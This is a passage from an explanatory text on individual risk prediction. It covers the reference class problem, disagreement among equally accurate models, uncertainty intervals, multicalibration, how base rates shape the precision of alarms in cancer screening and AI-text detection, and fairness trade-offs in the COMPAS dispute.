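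If there is no true probability, the reference class problem has no single right answer. People can choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the cases that matter to them. Höltgen shows that this can also let them predict the total payoff of a series of decisions. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to treat 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model, but accepts that the argument is weaker for a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, because nobody can count on calibration across so few cases.

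Other philosophers believe that real chances exist. Karl Popper argued in 1959 that a coin toss under given conditions has a propensity to come up heads, much as arsenic has a propensity to kill whoever eats it. David Lewis argued in 1980 that someone who learns only that the chance of an event is 0.6 should believe to degree 0.6 that it will happen. Lewis thought that such chances require a world that is not deterministic, and Popper developed his view in the context of quantum mechanics. If they are right, Maria may have a true risk, and the three models give better or worse estimates of it. This would explain the common intuition that a forecaster can be wrong about a probability, and not just differently informed.

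Dawid objects that these theories provide no way to calculate the chance of a single event except from frequencies in groups. Höltgen adds that quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations that no experiment can distinguish. Even if a coin toss has a quantum chance, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to compute it.

Even if real chances exist, no test against outcomes could show that a prediction of 30% equals Maria's. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates why with two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is either 0 or 1. The weather records of the two worlds would be indistinguishable.

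### How much good models disagree about one patient

Models can also disagree when they use the same features. When models are about equally accurate overall but give the same person different predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a form of the reference class problem. Most developers publish only one model, so users usually don't see the disagreement.

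Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured it for ovarian tumors. They started with 1,122 patients who had had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 as a fixed test group. They used the others to generate a synthetic dataset of 100,000 patients, so that they could also train models on large samples. Every model used the same six predictors, including the patient's age, tumor size and level of the blood marker CA125, to estimate the risk that the tumor was malignant.

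The researchers then varied the choices that different teams might reasonably make. They used 33 modelling approaches, 6 ways of measuring the predictors and handling missing values, and training data modelled on 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples at each of three sample sizes, so every test patient had 59,400 predicted risks for each size.

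They measured the spread for one patient as the width of the range containing the middle 95% of predictions. They also counted how many models differed from the majority on whether the patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for recommending surgery. The table compares these results with those of 100 models that used a single approach and varied only in their training sample.

| What varied | Training patients | Mean 95% range | Models disagreeing with the majority | Mean AUROC |
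|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.92 |
| Sample only | 2,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.92 |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.93 |
| Everything | 400 | 0.46 | 12% | 0.92 |
| Everything | 2,000 | 0.41 | 11% | 0.93 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% | 0.93 |

With 10,000 training patients, sampling alone changed a patient's predicted risk by only about 4 percentage points. When modelling, measurement and hospital also varied, the average range was 39 points. For one patient, the predictions covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. Larger samples nearly eliminated the disagreement due to sampling but barely reduced the rest. The average AUROC did not reflect any of this variation.

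Not all of these models were equally good, however. When everything varied, the AUROC of individual models trained on 10,000 patients ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some were badly calibrated, and some had no clinical value by the study's measure. Careful testing would have rejected some of them, which would probably have narrowed the range of predicted risks. Malignancy was also common, at 37%, and the range tends to be smaller for rare events. But the researchers used the same six predictors throughout, and changing the predictors is what moved Maria's risk from 50% to 20%. They believe they probably underestimated the full uncertainty.

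Barreñada and colleagues still defend the use of such models. They argue that a decision strategy has to benefit the population as a whole, for example by being cost-effective, and that it can do so without a trustworthy risk for each person. Two models can be equally useful even if they recommend treatment for partly different patients. This is a good argument for a hospital choosing a policy, but it offers less to the individual patient, because an equally good model might have given her different advice. The researchers therefore want models to inform decisions without determining them.

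### Reporting the uncertainty of each estimate

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that medical models indicate how uncertain each predicted risk is. CRASH, an online tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, already does so. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability by six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another tool for such patients, gives the risk without an interval.

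Developers can compute such an interval for almost any kind of model by bootstrapping. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, then refit the model and record its prediction for the person. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these predictions form the interval. Riley and colleagues did this for two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one developed on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of them. For one person, the model from the smaller sample gave a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

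Intervals can also show that a model is less reliable for some groups than for others. Riley and colleagues cite a model predicting the need for urgent care after chemotherapy, whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for Asian or White patients. Predictions are generally less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics, because the development data contain few patients like them.

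A later test of the model can give a different kind of interval. One study tested a model that predicts the risk of breast cancer returning within five years. Among women with a predicted risk of 80%, the 95% interval for the actual rate was 78% to 100%. Among those with a predicted risk of 20%, it was about 25% to 45%, so the prediction was probably too low for them. Each interval is for the overall rate among women with the same prediction, however much they differ in other ways.

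Neither kind of interval describes the person's own outcome. Dawid criticizes a group of researchers who confused uncertainty about an outcome with uncertainty about its probability. They imagined a game in which a player draws a card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. The chance of winning is 75%, but for a single draw they calculated a "95% confidence interval" of 12% to 99%. The player doesn't know which card will come up, but does know that the chance of winning is 75%.

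Another way to express the uncertainty is as a number of patients. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues proposed this in *Effective sample size* (2023), so that a doctor could say that a risk is "effectively based on 55 patients like you". If a doctor had records of n patients identical to this one, the observed event rate would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size is the n at which this equals the variance of the model's prediction. For a risk of 20%, 55 patients correspond to a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 31%. The researchers found effective sample sizes below 30 for some patients, even though they had developed their models on more than 23,000 people.

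The original formulas for effective sample size covered only certain regression models. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, applying five types of model to deaths after heart attacks. According to a summary on the HealthManagement site, *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, the models had broadly similar discrimination and calibration, but their predictions for individuals varied widely. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the median effective sample size was 4. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could withhold any prediction with an effective sample size below 10, which for this random forest would mean withholding predictions for at least half the patients.

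But effective sample sizes and bootstrap intervals reflect only the uncertainty due to sampling, which was the smaller part of the uncertainty in the ovarian study. With 10,000 training patients, sampling alone produced a range of 0.04, compared with 0.39 when everything varied. So although a wide interval is a good reason to distrust a prediction, a narrow one is only a weak reason to trust it.

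### Calibration within many subgroups

Another approach is to demand more from the model itself. The model that uses only A is calibrated overall but wrong for everyone with B. It gives 30% to people with only B, of whom 50% have the event, and 50% to people with both features, of whom 70% do. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out. It requires a model to be calibrated within every subgroup on a chosen list. In symbols,

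E[Y | p(X) = v and X is in S] = v

for every value v and every subgroup S on the list. The subgroups can overlap, so the same woman may count among people over 60, people with diabetes, and people over 60 with diabetes. If the list consists of the people with A, without A, with B and without B, only the model using both features passes.

Developers can build such a model by repeated correction. They look for a subgroup in which the event rate among cases with a given prediction differs from that prediction, shift the predictions for those cases, and check again. The data they need grows only modestly with the number of subgroups. Gopalan and Hu give the example of patients with an unusual medical history, who may be too few to affect a model's overall calibration. If that history is on the list of subgroups, the predictions must be calibrated for these patients too. Multicalibration on a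 rich enough list also ensures that a model predicts well in general, which ordinary calibration doesn't.

Multicalibration therefore makes Maria's prediction more specific to her, because the prediction must be consistent with the event rate in every listed group she belongs to. But if C is not on the list, a model can pass by giving 30% to everyone with only A, or by giving 10% to those with C and 50% to those without it, so Maria's risk could still be 30% or 10%.

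As Roth and colleagues point out, a model that was perfectly calibrated in every possible group, down to single individuals, would have to give the true individual probabilities. But nobody can check this when each exact input occurs only once, as with mammograms. Multicalibration therefore lies between moderate and strong calibration.

### Testing two models against each other

Roth and colleagues prove that when several models fit the data, two people who accept that data can't each simply choose the model they like. If their models disagree often enough, they can test them on the cases where they disagree.

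Suppose models f and g differ by more than ε on a share α of the population. The analyst splits this share into the cases where f is higher and the cases where g is higher. The larger group contains at least α/2 of the population. Within it, the average predictions of f and g differ by more than ε, so the observed event rate is at least ε/2 away from one of them. Because the group is large, the analyst can measure its event rate accurately and show that at least one model is wrong.

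The analyst then corrects that model by adding the same amount, Δ, to all its predictions in the group, so that their average matches the observed rate. If the group makes up a share μ of the population, this lowers the model's Brier score by exactly μΔ². The analyst repeats these steps until the share of the population on which the models differ by more than ε is below α. The process must end, because every correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and no Brier score can go below 0.

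Here is the procedure applied to the model using A and the model using B, with ε set at 15 percentage points.

| Group | Event rate | Model using B | Model using A, before | Model using A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| A only | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B only | 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

At first the models differ by 30 points for people with only A and for people with only B. In both groups the model using A is further from the event rate, so the analyst corrects it by 20 points in each. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score by 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01, so the two together lower it from 0.23 to 0.21. The models now differ by 10 points in every group, and the procedure stops.

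Maria's two predictions are now 30% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%. But people with neither feature still get 30% and 20%, although the event happens to only 10% of them. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. Every correction makes a model more accurate, but the procedure stops once the models agree, even if both are still wrong.

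The method also worked in practice when Behzad and colleagues first implemented it, on five standard datasets about subjects such as crime, income and credit. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions, and the method quickly made the models in each pair almost identical. Another advantage over averaging several models is that if one model is accurate for a large enough minority group, the others become more accurate for that group too, whereas averaging can reduce that accuracy.

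But the guarantee depends on both sides accepting the same data. In the ovarian study, part of the disagreement came from differences between hospitals and from different ways of measuring the same tumor. People would have to agree on which hospitals' patients and which measurements to use before they could reconcile those models.

The procedure also needs new cases with known outcomes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs 1/(α³ε²) of them to guarantee the result, while estimating the event rate in a single group that makes up a share α of the population takes 1/(αε²). Roth and colleagues call the procedure's requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. But if α is a tenth, the procedure needs about 100 times as many cases as the single-group estimate, and the number it needs grows quickly as α shrinks.

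Finally, two reconciled models may still disagree about some people. Suppose the models are within one percentage point of each other for 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But because such people are few, it is practical for an institution to treat them differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favorable to them. However, the institution needs a second model to identify these people, and Barreñada and colleagues note that we usually see only one.

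## Why can an accurate model be wrong about most of the cases it flags?

Many people who use a model never see its probabilities. The software shows them only a flag when the probability exceeds a threshold, such as a box drawn on a scan or a warning that an essay looks AI-written. The usual measures of how well a model flags cases are sensitivity, the share of cases with the event that it flags, and specificity, the share of cases without the event that it leaves unflagged. But someone looking at a flagged case needs the positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, which is the share of flagged cases that have the event.

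### Counting the alarms

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases have the event, and a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| **Total** | **100** | **9,900** | **10,000** |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are right, so the PPV is 8.3%. The model wrongly flags 10% of the cases without the event, but there are 99 times as many of those as cases with it. If half of the 10,000 cases had the event, the same model would give 4,500 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, so 90% of its flags would be right.

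Reading "the model flags 90% of cases with the event" as "90% of flagged cases have the event" confuses P(flag | event) with P(event | flag). Statisticians call this mistake transposing the conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. Experiments with doctors and others have shown that it is common.

Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged cases, or about 0.1%, have the event. A model can therefore be good at ruling an event out even when most of the cases it flags don't have it.

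### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

With π for the base rate, the same count gives a general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The top line is the share of all cases that are true alarms, and the bottom line is the share that are alarms of either kind. This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. It is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event:

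odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the model flags a case with the event as a case without it. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. That is one chance in 12, the same 8.3% as before. For an unflagged case, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 1/9, so the odds fall to 1 to 891.

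The likelihood ratio stays at 9 in every row of this table.

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

At a base rate of 1%, most flags are right only if the likelihood ratio is above 99. When an event is this rare, a small gain in specificity raises the PPV far more than a large gain in sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity to 100% leaves the 990 false alarms in place, so the PPV only reaches 9.2%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead cuts the false alarms to 99 and lifts the PPV to 48%.

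A calibrated probability needs no such correction, because it already accounts for the base rate in the population where it is calibrated. Model A, the calibrated rain model, gave a probability of 0.40 on 200 days and 0.80 on 100 days. If it flags all 300 days, the average forecast among them is 0.53, and it rained on 160 of them, which is also 53%. For a calibrated model, the PPV is the average prediction among the flagged cases. A user who sees only the flag doesn't have these probabilities. If the base rate changes, the probabilities themselves become wrong until someone corrects them.

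### Why accuracy and AUROC hide the false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. The model in the example has an accuracy of 90% at both base rates, but its PPV is 8.3% at the lower base rate and 90% at the higher one. At a base rate of 1%, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%, which is higher than the model's, even though it finds no events.

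The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem for another reason. It is calculated by comparing pairs of cases, one with the event and one without, however rare the event is, so the base rate doesn't affect it. If the example model outputs only a flag, its AUROC is 0.90 at both base rates.

### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

RARE25, a 2025 competition, measured how misleading such numbers can be. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that develops with chronic acid reflux and sometimes leads to cancer. Doctors regularly examine patients with a camera, but well under 1% of patients develop cancer each year, so almost everything the doctors see is harmless. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams from seven countries built software to spot neoplasia, meaning early cancer or the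 abnormal growth that can precede it. The teams had 3,095 labelled training images, 158 of which showed neoplasia.

The hidden test set contained 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it. Neoplasia images made up 12% of the set, far more than in routine examinations. The organizers therefore scored every system on 1,000 resampled versions of the set. Each version kept all the normal images and included a random draw of neoplasia images, one for every 100 normal ones. The main measure was precision at 90% sensitivity, which is the share of flagged images that actually contain neoplasia when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the neoplasia images.

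Before the final test, two teams had scored well in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Jmees-inc reached an AUROC of 0.990, and UT averaged 0.946. In the final test, no team's precision reached 4%. The winner, IMSY, had a median precision of 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every correct flag.

Some of this disappointment came from worse ranking on new images. UT's AUROC had already dropped to 0.77 on a separate development set, and Jmees-inc warned that images from its earlier training might overlap with the competition's. But IMSY, the winner, still ranked images well, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a precision of 32% at 90% sensitivity on the full test set. These figures imply that it flagged about 27% of the normal images, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. With one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones, Bayes' theorem gives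 a precision of 3.3%, close to the 3.5% that the organizers measured. The rarity of neoplasia therefore explains nearly all of IMSY's drop from 32%. For half of its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, IMSY's system would have to flag fewer than 1% of normal images.

Another team, SAINTS, reported 97.25% accuracy on images held back from training. About 5% of the training images showed neoplasia, so a program that called every image normal would have been about 95% accurate. At the threshold that gave 97.25% accuracy, the SAINTS model found only 66% of the neoplasia images. At a lower threshold, it found 90% of them, but only 8.9% of the images it flagged showed neoplasia, even before the change to a rarer event.

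IMSY was one of only two teams to recalibrate their probabilities, and it used the expected ratio of 1 to 100. This could make its probabilities match observed frequencies more closely, but could not raise its score, which depends only on how the system ranks the images. The organizers recommend that developers of such software always report precision, with its uncertainty, at the sensitivity doctors need. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences, which Jaspers and colleagues say include longer procedures and doctors losing trust in the software.

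### Detectors of AI-written text

An AI-text detector may show a teacher "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that the percentage might be a probability, a rescaled model score, or the share of sentences that look AI-written. Even a true probability would depend on how common AI text was in the data used to calibrate the detector. For example, a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts could give misleading probabilities in a class where few students use AI.

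Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three AI-text detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and 297 that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the human passages, or 3.8%, and missed one AI passage. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Jabarian and Imas had earlier measured the same three detectors separately on several kinds of text, including news, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

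Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, and it flagged AI use in 9.1% of them (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Pangram makes so few false alarms on news that these rates are reasonable estimates of the true base rates. The last two columns below combine the highest rate (9.1%) and the lowest (0.7%) with the detectors' measured error rates.

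| Detector and type of text | Human texts flagged | PPV at 0.7% | PPV at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai on blogs, fiction and science | 3.8% | 15% | 72% |
| GPTZero on news | 1.0% | 41% | 91% |
| Originality.ai on news | 0.26% | 73% | 97% |
| Pangram on news | 0.08% | 90% | 99% |

All four rows have a sensitivity above 99%, yet at a base rate of 0.7% the share of correct flags ranges from 15% to 90%. Nearly all of that variation comes from the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity), which depends on the type of text as much as on the detector. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, so the first row understates the share of correct flags for a newspaper. The other rows somewhat overstate it, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit the texts they tested it on. Sensitivity also fell when the AI models imitated a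 particular author's style, with the three detectors missing between 10% and 18% of the passages.

A specificity measured on test texts may not hold in actual use. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an openly available version of the detector Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human-written test texts. They then ran it on web pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost no text on the web came from AI. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms often clustered on the same sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

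After correcting for such errors, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of the English-only pages and 20.2% of the bilingual pages contained AI text by August 2026. If the false positive rates had stayed the same and the detector caught 72% of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, 89% of its flags on English-only pages would be correct, but only 39% of those on bilingual pages would be. A user relying on the advertised 1% false positive rate would expect 95% of the flags on bilingual pages to be correct.

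Running another detector on the flagged texts can help. If the two detectors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two flags with a ratio of 9 each would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. Visokay and colleagues tested for this independence on 1.77 million old English-language pages. Two detectors that work in different ways both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. But two detectors from Pangram tended to miss the same AI texts. When detectors are similar, the second result adds less evidence than multiplying the ratios would suggest.

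Flags are much more trustworthy when AI use is common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to an American master's program that forbids AI-written essays. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with 0.8% before ChatGPT at the same setting. If the 0.8% false positive rate still held, fewer than one in 56 flagged applicants would be innocent.

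Often nobody knows the relevant base rate. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. To turn the flag into a probability, the judges would need to know how common AI text is among similar stories and how often the detector flags human-written ones. They would also face the reference class problem again, because they would have to decide which stories count as similar.

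### When groups have different base rates

The same arithmetic has consequences for fairness. Suppose a model flags people in two groups, and the event is more common in one of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the quantities in the table of alarms into an identity that holds in every group:

FPR = (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, which equals 1 minus the sensitivity. True alarms make up a share π × (1 − FNR) of the group, and there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for each true one. Multiplying these two quantities gives false alarms as a share of the group, and dividing the result by the share of people without the event, 1 − π, gives the identity for the false positive rate.

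Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups, each of which has 1,000 people.

| Base rate | People with the event | True alarms | False alarms | People without the event | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 233 | 500 | 47% |
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 93 | 800 | 12% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model detects the same share of events in each. But people without the event are four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. No adjustment to the model can remove this difference while keeping the PPV and the false negative rate equal across the groups.

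One can instead equalize the error rates, for example by using a separate threshold for each group, but a flag is then less likely to be correct in the group with the lower base rate. If the sensitivity is 70% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, 78% of flags are correct where the base rate is 50%, but only 47% are correct where it is 20%.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, software from Northpointe that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. American courts use such ratings in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, using records from Broward County, Florida. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues,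 2016) reported similar rates for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%).

The errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk.

Northpointe answered that a high rating was about equally reliable for both races, which is what matters to the judges who use it. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated for both races. ProPublica replied that the ratings look very different to the defendants whom the software wrongly labels future criminals.

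Both sides were right about the facts. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data Chouldechova analyzed, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If the PPV were 0.6 and the false negative rate 0.3 for both races, the difference in base rates alone would produce false positive rates of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Calibrated scores can therefore still produce unequal error rates.

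The base rates are open to question. They count new arrests, not new crimes, so any difference in how police treat the two groups affects them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity in errors, which was ProPublica's main point, remains. By Bayes' theorem, the share of high ratings that proved right would fall from 61% to about 52%.

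### Calibration against balance

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the probabilities themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- People with the event have the same average probability in both groups.
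- People without the event have the same average probability in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, giving a probability of 1 to everyone with the event and 0 to everyone else.

A short calculation shows why. In one group, let P be the average probability for people with the event and N the average for people without it. If the model is calibrated, its average prediction for the group equals the base rate:

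π = πP + (1 − π)N, and therefore N / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π)

If P and N are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is also the same, so the base rates on the right must be equal. The only exception is a perfect model, for which N and 1 − P are both 0 and the fraction is undefined. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and people with the event have an average predicted probability of 0.6 in both groups. People without the event must then average 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

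Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so dropping the software would not avoid the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a later proof that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

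A more accurate model reduces the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for a model that is calibrated overall, a weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals a single quantity, called the total unfairness budget. The calculation above shows the link to accuracy, since π(1 − P) and (1 − π)N both equal the model's Brier score within a group for which it is calibrated. As the Brier score falls towards 0 in every group, P moves towards 1 and N towards 0, so they can differ less between groups.

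*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that the impossibility results overstate the practical problem. It cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows violations to be small when base rates are close or predictions are good. The finding is less encouraging for a model like COMPAS, where the groups' base rates were 51% and 39% and about four in ten high ratings were wrong.

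### Which criterion should give way?

Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a criterion, but they call calibration within groups clearly crucial for a risk tool. Without it, people with the same score have different chances of the event depending on their group, which gives a judge or doctor a reason to treat them differently. This argument is strong when a person weighs the score with other evidence.

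When a flag automatically brings a penalty, a higher false positive rate for one group means more punishment for its members who would not reoffend, even if the model is calibrated. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone rated high-risk the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences differ by 10 months and the false positive rates are 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not. If a high rating instead leads to extra support, someone wrongly flagged may benefit, and the more serious harm may be to people the model misses.

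*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar view and suggests a different criterion for each use. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, it suggests equal false negative rates. For detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, it suggests equal false positive rates. For a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold, it favors calibration.

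This seems the most defensible answer, because the criteria protect different people. Calibration protects the person who has to interpret the number, and equal false positive rates protect people whom a mistaken flag would harm. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and a model can satisfy a chosen criterion and still do unequal harm because of how people use it. An institution that adopts a risk score should therefore publish the base rate, the PPV and both error rates for each group, so that the people affected can see which criterion it gave up.

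## What happens to a probability when the model is used on a different population?

People who have learned about false alarms sometimes adjust a calibrated probability for the base rate, which it already includes. Suppose Model A, the calibrated rain model, gives a 0.80 chance of rain, and someone objects that it rains on only 24% of days. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.19. Treating the forecast as new evidence and updating the 24% with Bayes' theorem gives 0.56. Both are wrong, because it rained on 80 of the 100 days with this forecast.

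Within the same population, only information that the model did not use can justify changing a calibrated probability. The mammogram software Allix5 doesn't use family history, so a doctor who knows that a woman's mother and sister had breast cancer has a reason to raise the woman's estimated risk. The doctor has no reason to lower it because of how common breast cancer is in that population.

In a population with a different base rate, however, the probabilities do need correcting.

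### Correcting for a new base rate

The simplest case is prior shift, also called label shift, in which the base rate changes but the distribution of features within each class does not. In the weather example, rainy days and dry days each look the same as before, but the proportion of rainy days is different.

Let π₀ be the base rate in the old population. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event for a case with inputs x are

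old odds = π₀ / (1 − π₀) × P(x | event) / P(x | no event)

In the new population the base rate is π₁. The last fraction stays the same, because cases of each class look the same as before:

new odds = π₁ / (1 − π₁) × P(x | event) / P(x | no event)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes that fraction and leaves the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

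Suppose a model trained on balanced data, where half the cases have the event, gives a case a probability of 0.90. The old odds are 9 and the old base-rate odds are 1. If the event happens to 1% of the new population, the new base-rate odds are 1/99. The new odds are 9/99, or 1/11, so the corrected probability is 0.083. The table shows how far other probabilities from this model would fall.

| Probability on balanced data | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
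|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The formula multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. The formula also works when the outcome is more common in the new population. Suppose we use Model A in a wetter town, where it rains on 468 of 1,000 days instead of 240.

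| Model A's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 305 | 39 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 285 | 117 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 240 | 156 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 170 | 156 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Every original forecast is now too low. The correction multiplies all the odds by 2.79 and makes the model perfectly calibrated again.

Correct probabilities don't always lead to better yes-or-no answers. Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, studied prior shift with 185,432 images of cells from colorectal cancers. Classification depended far more on how well the model's features separated the cell types than on the size of the shift, and the best-separated types needed no correction. However, the researchers scored only the final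 labels, so the probabilities for those types could still have been wrong.

### Three ways a population can change

The formula fails if more than the base rate has changed. Statisticians distinguish prior shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but cases with the same inputs have the same chance of the event as before. For example, a clinic might have older patients than the hospital that supplied the training data, but the same risk at each age. The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, as when a new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same inputs as before.

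| Change | What stays the same | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | How cases of each class look | The formula, with the new base rate |
| Covariate shift | The chance of the event for each exact input | None if the model is right for every input; otherwise, recalibration on old cases weighted to resemble the new ones |
| Changed relation | Neither of these | New labelled cases, to recalibrate or retrain the model |

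Covariate shift can make a perfectly calibrated model miscalibrated. In the earlier example with Maria, the model using only feature A predicted 50% for everyone with A, because half of them also had B and the event rates were 30% without B and 70% with it. In a clinic where 80% of the people with A also have B, the event happens to 62% of them, but the model still predicts 50%. The model using both features remains correct because the risk given both features hasn't changed.

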